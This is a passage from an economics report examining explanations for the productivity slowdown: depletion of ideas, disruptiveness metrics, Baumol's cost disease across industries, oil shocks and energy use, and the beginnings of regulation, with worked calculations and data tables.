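The argument's weakness is that it works backwards from the growth record. The steam engine and the railway could also be invented only once, yet growth did not slow when they had spread. Predicting a slowdown requires knowing that no comparable inventions are coming, which a list of past inventions cannot show. Gordon did forecast, as Bloom and colleagues report, that the fast growth of 1996–2004 was temporary and that productivity growth would at best return to its 1973–96 rate, but it has been faster than that since 2019. The great inventions remain a good explanation for the boom, and so for part of the fall in growth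 when it ended.

### The dispute over disruptiveness

Citations offer another way to look for a decline in important ideas. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers had become less disruptive since 1945 and patents since 1976. They used about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A work is disruptive in their sense if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work on which it was based:

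disruptiveness = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later works that cite the paper but not its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite its references but not the paper. A paper with A = 6, B = 2 and C = 2 scores 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 means the paper makes its predecessors unnecessary.

If a database has no references for a paper, B and C in the formula must both be zero, so the paper gets the highest score if any other paper cites it. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing references, which are more common in records of older papers, produced much of the apparent decline. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found that the patent data left out references to patents from before 1976, which made patents from the late 1970s look more original than they were. Correcting this made the decline much smaller. Longer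 reference lists may also lower the scores of recent papers, because a later author is more likely to cite at least one item on a long list.

Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline in disruptiveness remains after excluding works without references. The direction of the trend may therefore be right, but its size is uncertain. Even an accurately measured decline would be weak evidence about the slowdown. The decline in papers' disruptiveness began in 1945, so it ran through the quarter-century of fastest productivity growth. A discovery can also be valuable because it builds on earlier work instead of replacing it.

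### Testing depletion on timing

If the depletion of easy ideas were the only influence on growth, progress should have been fastest when people had discovered almost nothing. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* points out that hunter-gatherers had the easiest discoveries still ahead of them, yet they had hardly any growth. For most of history, the number of people looking for ideas and the quality of their tools must have increased faster than ideas became harder to find.

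Roodman sees no clear trend in how hard ideas were to find in the long record before recent decades. If anything, output in the first industrial century was surprisingly high, the opposite of what increasing difficulty would produce. Research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to growth, can still fall for thousands of years while growth accelerates. On Roodman's curve, an economy that becomes ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast. If the number of researchers also rose tenfold, each one would contribute only about a third as much growth as before.

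So even a well-documented fall in research productivity cannot by itself explain why acceleration ended when it did. Either β must have risen, so that each advance made the next one harder by more than before, or research effort must have stopped growing fast enough. Growth in output per head at the frontier had stopped accelerating by around 1900, but no figures can show which of these happened then, because Bloom and colleagues' series for the American economy starts in the 1930s.

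Calculations for this report from their figures show that research productivity fell by about 5.4% a year between the 1930s and the 1960s and 4.9% a year between the 1960s and the early 2000s, with no sign of a sudden deterioration after the 1960s. The implied β is somewhat higher in the later period because TFP also grew more slowly, but any other cause of slow growth would raise it too.

Growth in research effort changed more clearly, falling from about 5.2% a year between the 1930s and the 1980s to about 2.4% a year from then until the early 2000s. With β at 3, this would eventually cut TFP growth from 1.7% to 0.8% a year, and half the fall would take about 16 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the global productivity slowdown since the early 2000s. The size and approximate date fit that slowdown, but a gradual decline does not explain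 the internet boom or its abrupt end. The calculation covers only American research. If discoveries in China, South Korea and elsewhere now contribute to the frontier, growth in the relevant research effort slowed by less.

The break of 1973 came too early and too suddenly for this explanation. Even if American research had stopped growing altogether that year, with β at 3, TFP growth would have taken about 17 years to fall from 2% a year to 1%. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, TFP growth averaged zero over the eight years after 1973.

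## Industry accounts: slow-growing services and Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease can lower national productivity growth even if raising productivity gets no harder in any industry, because spending shifts towards industries where productivity grows slowly.

### From wages to prices to spending

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, started by distinguishing industries by the role of labour. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product. Buyers of an air conditioner do not care how many hours of work went into it, so firms can keep reducing the hours. In teaching or live performance, people pay for the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of work, and neither critics nor audiences would welcome an attempt to cut that.

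Wages connect the two kinds of work. Musicians' pay can lag behind factory pay for a while, but if it kept falling further behind, nobody would become a musician. Suppose that everyone earns $20 an hour and that one hour of factory work produces one lamp. The quintet costs $50 in wages and the lamp $20. If factory productivity and all wages grow by 2% a year, both double in 35 years. The lamp still costs $20, because it now takes half an hour of work at $40 an hour, but the quintet costs $100 because it takes as many hours of work as before.

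The effect on spending depends on how buyers respond to the higher price. If people still buy one performance for every ten lamps after the price of a performance doubles, the share of their spending that goes on music rises from 20% to 33%. If they halve the number of performances per lamp, the share stays at 20%. The slow industry takes a growing share only if demand falls by less than the price rises, or if people want more of the service as they get richer. Baumol thought higher education would take a growing share, while theatres, fine restaurants and handmade furniture would lose customers.

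Baumol's gloomiest result assumes that the two kinds of output stay in fixed proportion. If productivity in the slow sector does not grow at all and the total workforce is constant, then:

growth of output = r × share of workers in the fast sector

Here r is productivity growth in the fast sector. With r at 3% and workers split equally between the two sectors, output grows by 1.5% a year. But the slow sector needs a growing share of workers for its output to keep pace, and after 50 years only 18% of workers remain in the fast sector. Growth is then about 0.5% a year, and it continues to fall towards zero.

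The American economy has not followed this extreme case. Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), examined American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that those with slow productivity growth became more expensive and took a larger share of the economy, as Baumol predicted. But their real output also shrank relative to that of other industries, so buyers did respond to the higher prices.

### The formula

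For TFP, the effect of changing shares follows from simple arithmetic:

aggregate TFP growth = sum of (each industry's share of value added × its TFP growth)

Suppose TFP grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If services make up 40% of the economy's value added (sales minus purchases from other industries), aggregate TFP growth is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.2%. If they make up 70%, it is 1.6%. Growth has fallen by 0.6 percentage points, although neither industry has slowed. The fall equals the 30-point rise in the services share times the 2-point gap between the two growth rates.

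Growth in output per hour also depends on workers moving between industries, because industries differ in their level of productivity as well as its growth rate. Nordhaus (2002) therefore split growth in output per hour into three parts. The pure productivity effect is growth within industries, with their shares held fixed. The Baumol effect comes from changes in those shares. The Denison effect comes from workers moving to industries where an hour of work produces more or less.

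Computing shows why an industry that makes very rapid progress does not take over the economy and raise its growth rate. If the price of computing halves and buyers use twice as much, they spend the same amount. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) finds that the number of transistors in a person's pocket has increased about 100 million times since the early 1970s. Yet information technology's share of American value added has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s, because prices fell so fast.

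Even an industry with only 2.5% of value added would add half a percentage point a year to national TFP growth if its own TFP grew by 20% a year. That is more than total American TFP growth in 2005–18. The Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* reports that the industries producing information technology averaged 2.5% of American output after the war, but supplied most of the country's TFP growth after the 1970s. Their contribution would have kept rising if their share had grown with their output. Jones calls the slow tasks that remain "weak links" and expects them to delay the gains from AI in the same way.

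### How much changing shares have slowed American growth

Nordhaus's estimates of the drag in 1948–2001 range from 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method. They compare growth at the industry shares of the period's first years with growth at the shares of its last years, so they measure the effect of the whole half-century's shift. Only part of that shift can have contributed to the slowdown of 1973. If the shares changed at a steady pace, a little under half of the shift took place between the middle of 1948–73 and the middle of 1974–95, which would have lowered growth by 0.12 to 0.40 points. Growth in output per hour fell by about 1.7 points, so changing shares would account for 7% to 24% of the fall.

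Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, used data on 63 American industries to calculate how fast TFP would have grown if each industry had kept its average share from 1948–52. They then compared the result with actual growth.

| Period | Actual TFP growth (% a year) | Growth at early post-war shares (% a year) | Drag (percentage points) |
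|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.09 |
| 1959–69 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| 1969–79 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1979–89 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 1989–99 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 2009–19 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Whole period | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Without a drag of 0.24 points a year over seventy years, TFP in 2019 would have been 18% higher. The 0.24-point estimate is lower than most of Nordhaus's partly because Duernecker and colleagues compare the early shares with the actual shares of each year, whereas Nordhaus uses the final ones. In the goods and services example, Nordhaus's method gives a drag of 0.6 points, while theirs would give 0.3 if the services share rose steadily from 40% to 70%.

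They conclude that the slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s would have been considerably milder and shorter without the shift between industries. Their figures support the claim about length better than the claim about severity. Between the 1960s and the 1970s, actual TFP growth fell by 0.75 points, while growth at fixed industry shares fell by 0.77, so changing shares explain none of the initial drop. They matter in the 1980s, when growth at fixed shares partly recovered but actual growth did not. Of the total fall of 0.82 points between the 1960s and the 1980s, changing shares account for about a third and slower growth within industries for two thirds.

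By the 2010s the drag was smaller than in the 1960s, even though services had become a much larger part of the economy, because the drag depends on the gap between industries' growth rates as well as on their shares. Baily and Gordon, in *Measurement Issues*, found that after 1973 American productivity hardly grew outside manufacturing, while in 1979–87 manufacturing productivity grew faster than it had during the post-war boom. Shifts out of manufacturing therefore lowered overall productivity growth considerably in the 1980s, but they lowered it less once manufacturing productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s.

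For output per hour, which Duernecker and colleagues adjust for workers' skills, the average drag is only 0.16 points. Many slow-growing industries have high levels of productivity, so a worker who moves into one raises output at first. Many also added capital faster than other industries. In the 1970s the shift between industries instead raised growth in output per hour by 0.20 points, which Duernecker and colleagues suspect was a side effect of the oil shocks.

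### Services and ageing since 2000

In *Fully Grown*, Vollrath (2021) tries to explain a later and differently defined slowdown. American output per head grew by 2.25% a year in 1950–2000 and by 1.00% a year in 2000–16. Vollrath attributes 0.80 points of this 1.25-point fall to smaller families and ageing, 0.20 to the shift from goods to services, 0.15 to workers and business moving less between firms, and 0.10 to people moving less between regions. He attributes none of it to taxes, regulation, trade or inequality.

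This makes demography the main cause, but not through the feedback loop between people and ideas. In Vollrath's accounts, changes in the ratio of workers to population added 0.45 points a year to growth before 2000 and subtracted 0.35 afterwards, a swing of 0.80 points. Vollrath explains in an article for the LSE that the baby boomers raised this ratio when they reached working age, since each adult had fewer children to support. The boost ended once they were all at work and reversed as they retired. None of this directly affects output per hour, so it cannot explain the slowdowns in productivity.

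The shift to services matters more for that narrower question, making up 0.20 of the 0.45 points that Vollrath does not attribute to demography. However, these figures are not fully consistent with the same accounts' estimate that productivity growth fell by only 0.25 points, from 1.51% to 1.26% a year. That fall also looks small because the base period, 1950–2000, includes the weak years after 1973. In *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, a discussion of Vollrath's book, Clancy accepts that services are important but notes that TFP growth also slowed within several sectors.

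Goldin and colleagues find that changing industry shares account for only 0.02 points of the 1.61-point slowdown in the United States after 2005. Slower growth within manufacturing contributed 0.76 points, more than any other industry, and slower growth within wholesale and retail trade contributed another 0.43. Shifts between industries were important only in Germany, where they account for 43% of the slowdown. The different base periods explain much of the disagreement with Vollrath, because industry shares change little in a decade but a good deal between the middle of the twentieth century and the beginning of the twenty-first.

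### The shift was too gradual to cause a sudden break

In Duernecker and colleagues' data, goods fell from 45% of American value added in 1947 to 20% in 2019. Output per unit of labour grew by 2.05% a year in goods and 1.24% in services. Multiplying the fall in the goods share by the difference in growth gives a slowdown of 0.2 percentage points over the whole period, or about 0.03 per decade. Shifts among individual industries add to this, but such a process cannot take 1.7 points off growth within a few years.

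The shift towards slow-growing services began long before the slowdown. Baumol was writing about it in 1967, when productivity was still growing fast. Goldin and colleagues note that by 1972 Nordhaus was already using a shift towards less productive industries to explain weaker productivity growth in 1965–71. Three decades later, Nordhaus found that productivity growth had slowed within the industries themselves. According to the NBER's *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005), a summary of that research, the industries that the energy crises hit hardest account for about two thirds of the fall in productivity growth between 1959–73 and 1973–95.

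The gradual shift of spending to slower-growing industries could still help to explain why growth at the frontier did not accelerate during the twentieth century. It may have roughly offset faster and faster progress within industries. The post-war figures offer little support for this. With industry shares held fixed, American TFP growth would still have fallen from 1.3% a year in the 1960s to 0.6% in the 2010s, so progress within industries was not speeding up.

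### Fast services and poor measurements

Services differ among themselves more than Baumol's two groups suggest. Duernecker and colleagues estimate these average growth rates for output per unit of labour since the war:

| Industry | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 4.7 |
| Air transport | 4.5 |
| Wholesale trade | 2.8 |
| Retail trade | 2.1 |
| All goods industries | 2.1 |
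| Education | 0.7 |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | 0.1 |
| Restaurants and bars | −0.5 |

Baumol predicted that productivity in retailing would stay relatively constant, arguing that improvements such as supermarkets and self-service could not continue indefinitely. Retail productivity has since kept pace with that of the goods industries. An industry's place in Baumol's scheme therefore depends on what people invent for it as well as on the nature of the work. Duernecker and colleagues compared 1947–83 with 1983–2019 and found that 15 of the 37 service industries moved between the faster- and slower-growing groups, although these 15 made up only about a fifth of services by value.

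Negative productivity growth over seventy years is hard to take literally, since restaurants are unlikely to have become steadily worse at producing meals. Duernecker and colleagues suggest that expensive restaurants, which use more staff per meal, may have replaced cheap ones. If statisticians count the extra staff but miss the improvement in the meals, measured productivity falls. Tighter regulation or a more skilled workforce can also lower their measure. The Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* notes that more than a third of American output now comes from sectors, such as health care, whose productivity has declined since 2000, and finds Vollrath's explanation for this unconvincing.

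*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) defends the theory by arguing that a constant error in measuring the level of productivity does not affect its growth rate. That is correct, but missed improvements in quality accumulate every year, so they do affect measured growth. Suppose service productivity really grows by 2% a year and statisticians record 1%. In the earlier example, measured aggregate growth fell from 2.2% to 1.6% as the services share rose from 40% to 70%, but true growth would fall only from 2.6% to 2.3%. Measurement error would then account for half of the measured slowdown, even though the error within services had not changed.

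Industries whose output is easier to measure provide better evidence for the theory. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* cites two studies, one by Nordhaus, in which Baumol's predictions held in these industries too. Poor measurement therefore probably exaggerates the cost disease rather than creating it.

Another objection, which the economist Nicholas Oulton raised in 2001, is that productivity growth in services sold to other firms also raises the productivity of making the final product. Suppose that manufacturers' own TFP grows by 3% a year, and that they buy business services worth 20% of their final sales, with TFP growth of 1%. Total TFP then grows by 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.2%. If purchases of services rise to 40% of sales, total TFP grows by 3.4%, so a shift towards the industry with slower TFP growth has raised total growth.

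This works only if TFP in business services is rising. In 2019, Jochen Hartwig and Hagen Krämer checked six of the seven largest rich economies and found that it was falling, so the growing use of these services lowered overall growth. Oulton suspects that the negative figures are measurement errors, and his corrections turn them positive. Neither side fully trusts the data that determine whether the growing use of business services raises or lowers overall growth.

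### Whether the drag will get worse

Duernecker and colleagues expect the drag to weaken. Goods have already fallen to a fifth of the American economy, and in their model the share falls by only another 9 percentage points by 2089. Changes within services matter more from now on. They divide services into a faster group, where productivity has grown by 2.35% a year, and a slower group, where it has grown by 0.33%. If the slower group took over, aggregate growth would fall towards that group's rate.

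Whether that happens depends on two opposing forces. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on slow-growing services such as health care, but those services also become more expensive, which encourages people to buy other things. The slower group's share of services spending rose until about 1970, then levelled off just as its relative price began to climb faster. Duernecker and colleagues infer that households treat the two groups as substitutes. In their model, if the slower group's productivity grows slowly enough, its rising price eventually leads so many households to switch that the faster group comes to dominate instead.

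If industry growth rates stay at their 1999–2019 levels, aggregate productivity growth in the model falls from 0.81% a year in 2019–39 to 0.74% in 2069–89. Even with no productivity growth in the slower-growing services, aggregate growth falls only from 0.73% to 0.65% over the same periods.

The theoretical result depends on households substituting between the two groups, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 1. The estimate from national data is only 1.03, and a version of the model with the value set at exactly 1 fits almost as well, although surveys of household spending support a value above 1. The forecast for this century is more reliable than the theoretical result because it depends mainly on how little of the goods sector is left to shrink.

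### Why leaving the farm did not slow growth

The long acceleration in American output per hour that Kendrick described for the Boston Fed came while most farm workers were leaving the land. Baumol's cost disease should have slowed growth in that period too, because workers were leaving an industry with rising productivity, much as they later left factories. Machines and better methods let fewer farmers feed more people, and since people do not eat much more as they get richer, farming's share of spending shrank.

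The most likely reason is that many of the workers who left American farms went into factories and railways, where productivity was probably growing at least as fast as in agriculture. Changing shares slow growth only if workers and spending move to industries that improve more slowly, so by the formula this move would not have slowed growth and may have raised it. Growth would more likely have slowed in a country that moved straight from farming into personal services.

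Growth also depended on differences in the level of productivity between industries. Suppose that a farm worker produces $500 a year and a factory worker $1,000, and that 70% of workers are on farms. Average output is $650. If one in every hundred workers moves from farm to factory each year, the average rises by $5, which adds nearly 0.8 percentage points to growth even if productivity rises in neither industry. The true gain would be smaller if factory workers also had longer hours, better skills or higher living costs. Moves from factories into services do not reliably raise average output, because some services produce more per hour than manufacturing and others much less.

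In much of the world, workers were still moving from farms to other industries after 1970. Outside the rich countries, this shift should therefore have raised growth in output per head during the decades when world growth slowed. The gain is also temporary. In the example, a country with 5% of its workers left on farms could continue at the same pace for only five more years. America had gained most of what it could from this shift by the 1960s, while countries with many farmers in 1950 could keep gaining for another generation.

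## Oil shocks and energy use: whether energy held growth back

The timing of the oil shocks fits the productivity break much better than the gradual shift to services does. David and Krane (2026), in *Assessing the Potential Impact of an Oil Price Shock*, calculate that the real price of oil rose by more than 150% in the second half of 1973 and by about 125% in 1979. These two jumps, followed by a price collapse in 1986, come close to an experiment on whether expensive energy slows growth.

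Hamilton (1983), in *Oil and the Macroeconomy since World War II*, found that a sharp rise in the oil price had come before all but one of America's post-war recessions, typically by about nine months. But recessions usually end within a year or two, while productivity growth stayed low from 1973 until the mid-1990s.

### Productivity before the first shock

Barsky and Kilian (2004), in *Oil and the Macroeconomy Since the 1970s*, compare the price of imported oil with TFP growth in American manufacturing.

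| Period | Real price of imported oil (2000 dollars) | TFP growth in manufacturing (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 20.47 | 1.99 |
| 1960–73 | 17.72 | 1.18 |
| 1974–85 | 43.42 | 0.31 |
| 1986–2001 | 20.82 | 1.34 |

TFP growth was lowest when oil was most expensive, but it had already dropped by 0.8 percentage points between the first two periods, while oil was getting cheaper. Before the first oil shock, Nordhaus's *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* (1972) showed that annual growth in output per hour had fallen from 3.11% in 1948–55 to 2.51% in 1955–65 and 1.88% in 1965–71. Oil could therefore have caused the sharp drop after 1973, but not the earlier decline.

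Barsky and Kilian also doubt that the price rises came from outside the economy, as a true experiment would require. Some other industrial commodities rose in price about as much as oil in 1973–74 without an embargo. Most of the 1979 increase came more than six months after the Iranian revolution began, when Iran was exporting oil again. In their view, loose monetary policy around the world caused booms that raised the price of oil and were followed by recessions. This weakens the case that oil caused the recessions of the 1970s, but it does less to explain the long slowdown, since a monetary boom is no more likely than an oil shock to depress productivity growth for twenty years.

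### The cost-share calculation

Economists usually estimate the damage from an energy shortage with a simple formula:

percentage loss of output ≈ energy's share of costs × percentage fall in energy use

If energy makes up 4% of costs and firms use 10% less of it, output falls by 0.4%. The cost share matters because firms buy fuel until the last dollar's worth adds only a dollar to output. This calculation applies a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978 and assumes competitive markets in which firms can buy as much as they want at the going price. Barsky and Kilian treat 4% as an upper limit for oil's share of costs.

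With energy's share at 4%, a large and lasting effect is hard to obtain. A single price rise lowers the level of output once, after which growth should resume at its old rate. Energy use would have to fall by 25% every year to take 1 percentage point off annual growth. At the growth rates given earlier, the slowdown of 1973 left American output per hour 15% lower after ten years than it would otherwise have been. No plausible fall in energy use produces a loss of that size.

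The formula is accurate only for small changes. It implies that an economy that lost all its energy would lose just 4% of its output. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that electricity and the retailer Walmart each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, but that a large cut in electricity would do far more harm. When an input is hard to replace, a shortage raises its price so steeply that its share of costs rises, and each further cut does more damage. A better estimate therefore uses the average of the shares before and after the shock. If energy's share rises from 4% to 8% while its use falls by 10%, the estimated loss is 6% × 10% = 0.6% of output.

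For the oil shocks of the 1970s, this correction raises Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the loss from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%. World output in 1980 was about 12% below where it would have been had it kept growing at its 1960s rate, so even the larger loss is about a twentieth of the shortfall.

David and Krane use the same method for the oil shock of 2026. If a 50% price rise reduces American oil use by 5%, they calculate a loss of 0.17% of GDP. The loss reaches 0.83% if oil use falls by 15% and oil's share of GDP rises as much as it did in the 1970s. They warn that the method assumes flexible wages and prices, and that slow adjustment could make the loss larger.

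Estimates from past price changes, which include the effects of slow adjustment, are larger but still modest. *Oil Shocks in a Global Perspective* (Rasmussen and Roitman, 2011) finds that a 25% rise in the oil price typically lowers GDP in importing countries by about half a percent or less. In proportion, the 1973 rise would have lowered GDP by up to 3%, which is enough for a serious recession but only a fifth of the loss in American output per hour after ten years.

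### How oil could have done more damage

Michael Bruno and Jeffrey Sachs argued in 1985 that rigid wages made the shocks worse. Suppose that out of every $100 of sales a firm spends $4 on oil and $66 on wages, leaving $30 for its owners. If the price of oil doubles and the firm can neither raise its prices nor cut wages, the owners' share falls to $26, a drop of 13%. The firm then has reason to hire fewer people and invest less. However, Barsky and Kilian cite several studies in which American real wages fell after the shocks, and they find at best limited support for the theory in Europe and Japan. The theory also explains unemployment and weak investment better than it explains low TFP growth, because TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital.

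Dale Jorgenson described in 1984 how expensive energy could lower the growth rate of TFP as well as the level of output. If new technologies tend to use more energy in place of other inputs, high energy prices make them less profitable to adopt, and TFP grows more slowly while energy stays expensive. Jorgenson found this tendency in American technology. But the effect was small, according to Eichengreen, Park and Shin's review of the research in *The Global Productivity Slump* (2015).

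Higher fuel prices might also have made older machines too expensive to run. Statisticians would have kept counting these machines as capital, so the lost output would have appeared as a fall in TFP. Hulten, Robertson and Wykoff tested this in *Energy Obsolescence and the Productivity Slowdown* using second-hand prices, since a machine that costs too much to run should sell for less. Barsky and Kilian report that used equipment prices changed little after 1973, and that the prices of some energy-intensive machines rose.

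The best evidence for a large effect is that the industries most exposed to the energy crises account for about two thirds of the slowdown. Pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction slowed the most, according to the NBER summary of Nordhaus's work. Electric utilities, carmakers and airlines also contributed.

But a slowdown in these industries does not show that expensive energy slowed the rest of the economy. When oil prices rise, companies can profit from poorer wells, which take more hours of work per barrel. Output per hour in oil extraction then falls, even if no other industry becomes less productive. Utilities and carmakers also faced new pollution and safety rules at about the same time, so the effects of energy prices and regulation are hard to separate by comparing industries.

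Comparisons between places give less support to the energy explanation. In 1991, Ronald Moomaw and Martin Williams compared American states, whose industries differ widely in energy use. If expensive energy had been the main cause of the slowdown, the states that used the most should have slowed the most. Eichengreen and colleagues report that differences in energy use had no effect on how much TFP growth slowed.

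### Productivity slumps around the world

Eichengreen and colleagues searched for slumps in TFP growth in all countries with incomes above $4,000 per head. They compared growth in successive periods of five, seven or ten years, and counted a slump when it fell by at least 1 or 1.5 percentage points from a rate that was average or better. They found slumps in 77 countries under the loosest definition and in 52 under the strictest.

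Most rich countries had a productivity slump around the time of the oil shocks, but most slumps in rich countries between the 1950s and 2011 happened at other times, with clusters in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. Oil was cheap during much of that time, so a country can have a productivity slump without an oil shock.

Eichengreen and colleagues then tested which conditions made slumps more likely. Rising world oil prices and financial stress both had statistically significant effects, but the oil effect disappeared when they included their full set of other influences. Because a rise in the world oil price reaches every country in the same year, their estimate of its effect can also include the effects of anything else that happened worldwide that year.

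Countries in a slump tended to have lower domestic energy prices than others, the opposite of what we would expect if expensive energy had held growth back. However, the data on domestic prices start only in 1979 and partly reflect taxes and subsidies. By the loosest definition of a slump, the American one began in 1965–66, well before the first oil shock.

### The price collapse of 1986

The productivity slowdown continued after the oil price collapsed in 1986. In *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, Baily and Gordon (1988) found that it was continuing "with little relief". In Duernecker and colleagues' figures, American TFP growth in the 1990s was still less than half its rate in the 1960s.

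The manufacturing figures fit the energy explanation better. TFP growth in manufacturing averaged 1.34% a year in 1986–2001, slightly more than in 1960–73 but well below the rate in the 1950s. However, that average includes the computer boom of the late 1990s, which had other causes. The price of oil tripled in 1999–2000 without ending the boom.

One possible defence of the oil explanation is that any large price change disrupts an economy, whether the price goes up or down. In Hamilton's 1988 model, for example, workers lose time and output as they move between industries. Barsky and Kilian object that unemployment should then have risen when oil prices fell in 1986, as it had after the 1979 shock, but it did not. The damage may also have taken years to repair, because firms replace buildings and machines slowly. That could explain a delay of a few years, but growth in output per hour did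 not pick up until about a decade after oil became cheap.

### Energy use per head

A separate theory holds that growth depends on how much energy people use, whatever its price. The futurist J. Storrs Hall argues this in *Where Is My Flying Car?* A chapter published online as *Running on Empty* (2021) describes a centuries-long trend of about 7% annual growth in usable energy, which Hall calls the Henry Adams Curve. He attributes three percentage points of that growth to population, two to greater efficiency and two to higher energy use per head. American energy use per head stopped growing in the 1970s, and Hall blames this for slower progress in technology and living standards. He believes that continued growth was technologically feasible, so his theory is partly about regulation and the cost of nuclear power.

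*The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022) disputes Hall's trend of steady 2% growth in energy use. With firewood included, Americans used about 4 kilowatts per head throughout the nineteenth century. Use grew by 1.4% a year from 1897 to 1973, peaked at 12 kilowatts in 1979 and has since fallen to about 10. Hall's curve looks like steady 2% growth only because he added a constant 2.5 kilowatts to it and left out the bottom of the graph. Hall replies that firewood should not count, since people burned it for heat and not to drive machines. That is reasonable if the question is mechanical power, but leaving out firewood does not raise the 1.4% growth rate to 2%.

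Energy use does not explain well why growth stopped accelerating at the frontier, whatever its role after 1973. Output per head grew by about 1.7% a year through most of the nineteenth century while total energy use per head was flat. Energy use per head then rose threefold after 1897, just when growth in output per head had stopped accelerating.

After 1973, growth in energy use per head fell by about 1.8 percentage points, from 1.4% a year to −0.4%. If energy makes up 4% of costs, the cost-share formula implies that this would lower growth in output per head by roughly 0.07 of a point. The actual fall was about 0.7 points, so energy would need a weight of nearly 40%, ten times its share of costs, to explain all of it.

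Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr argue that energy deserves a weight far above its cost share. They focus on useful work, the part of a fuel's energy that becomes motion, heat or light after losses in engines and boilers. *A theoretical framework to consider energy transfers within growth theory* (2018) similarly argues that every productive process consists of energy transfers and that growth theory should start from them. Research described in Resilience's *Is the slowdown in productivity growth a result of energy costs?* found that output per hour in American manufacturing closely followed the amount of fuel used per hour.

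Energy is essential, but more of it would not necessarily raise growth. Workers with more machines produce more and burn more fuel, so output and energy use would rise together even if fuel were always plentiful. If an extra dollar of energy added ten dollars to output, firms could make enormous profits by buying more. For energy to have held growth back, something would have had to stop them for decades. Shortages, price controls or the design of existing machines could do so for a time, just as a lack of grid connections can delay a data centre today, but companies replace most machines within twenty years.

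### Running short of energy or learning to save it

Energy prices help show whether scarce energy slowed growth or slower growth reduced energy use. If a shortage had been holding growth back, energy prices and energy's share of income would have been high. Both were high from 1973 to the early 1980s. But Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, find that the share then fell steeply until the late 1990s and has no clear trend over the whole period since 1949. Energy use per head did not return to its old growth rate when energy became cheap again. People and firms could have bought more energy at low prices but chose not to, so weak demand explains those years better than a shortage does.

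Hassler and colleagues attribute the change to technology. Their estimates suggest that firms can hardly replace energy with labour or capital within a year, because existing machines need a fairly fixed amount of fuel. In a simplified version of their model:

output = the smaller of A × (capital and labour) and E × (fuel)

Here A measures how productively firms use capital and labour, and E measures how much output they get from each unit of fuel. Firms can get by with less fuel only by raising E, which takes new technology. The figures below for the growth of E are calculated from American data on fossil fuels, excluding fuel for private cars.

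| Period | Fuel price | Growth of E (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–73 | Falling | 0.15 |
| 1973–81 | Rising | 3.69 |
| 1982–98 | Falling | 1.80 |
| Late 1990s–2009 | Rising | 2.35 |

Fuel-saving sped up when prices rose and slowed when they fell, which supports the idea that firms responded to prices. But E grew twelve times as fast in 1982–98 as before 1973, even though for most of that time oil was not much more expensive than in the 1960s. Technology developed during the crisis probably stayed in use. A shift from heavy industry towards services also raises output per unit of fuel without any new technology, so the figures overstate invention.

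On this account, oil could have slowed productivity growth only if fuel-saving research took scientists and money away from other research. Krusell, Olovsson and Hassler (2011) present a model in *Directed Energy-Saving Technical Change* in which an oil shock speeds up fuel-saving and causes a productivity slowdown for this reason. In the American data, each additional percentage point of growth in A went with 1.23 points less growth in E. If that were the true trade-off, the faster growth of E after 1973 would have reduced growth in A by nearly 1.9 points, enough to explain the whole slowdown.

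The estimate is almost certainly too high. It comes from the same decades it would explain, and A began to slow around 1970, before the first shock. It also implies that energy would eventually take nearly half of national income, about ten times its actual share since the war. A later version, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (2019), puts the long-run share a little below 10%. In the earlier model, a share of 10% would mean giving up nine points of growth in E for each point of growth in A. The diverted research would then have reduced A's growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, and by less once fuel became cheap and firms had less reason to save it.

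## Regulation: statistical estimates and stalled industries

The United States tightened its rules on pollution, safety and land use around the time of the oil shocks, so regulation is the other main candidate to explain a sudden break in productivity. A power station that must clean its smoke uses more equipment and workers to produce the same electricity. Permit hearings delay new factories. Testing requirements raise the cost of bringing a new medicine to market, which would appear as falling research productivity in the drug figures given earlier.

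A single rule lowers output once. If compliance adds 2% to a firm's costs and the firm phases it in over ten years, productivity growth is about 0.2 percentage points a year lower for a decade and then recovers. For growth to stay low, regulators must keep adding rules, or the rules must discourage invention. Rules may also interact. Ten rules form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of rules could more than double their cost.

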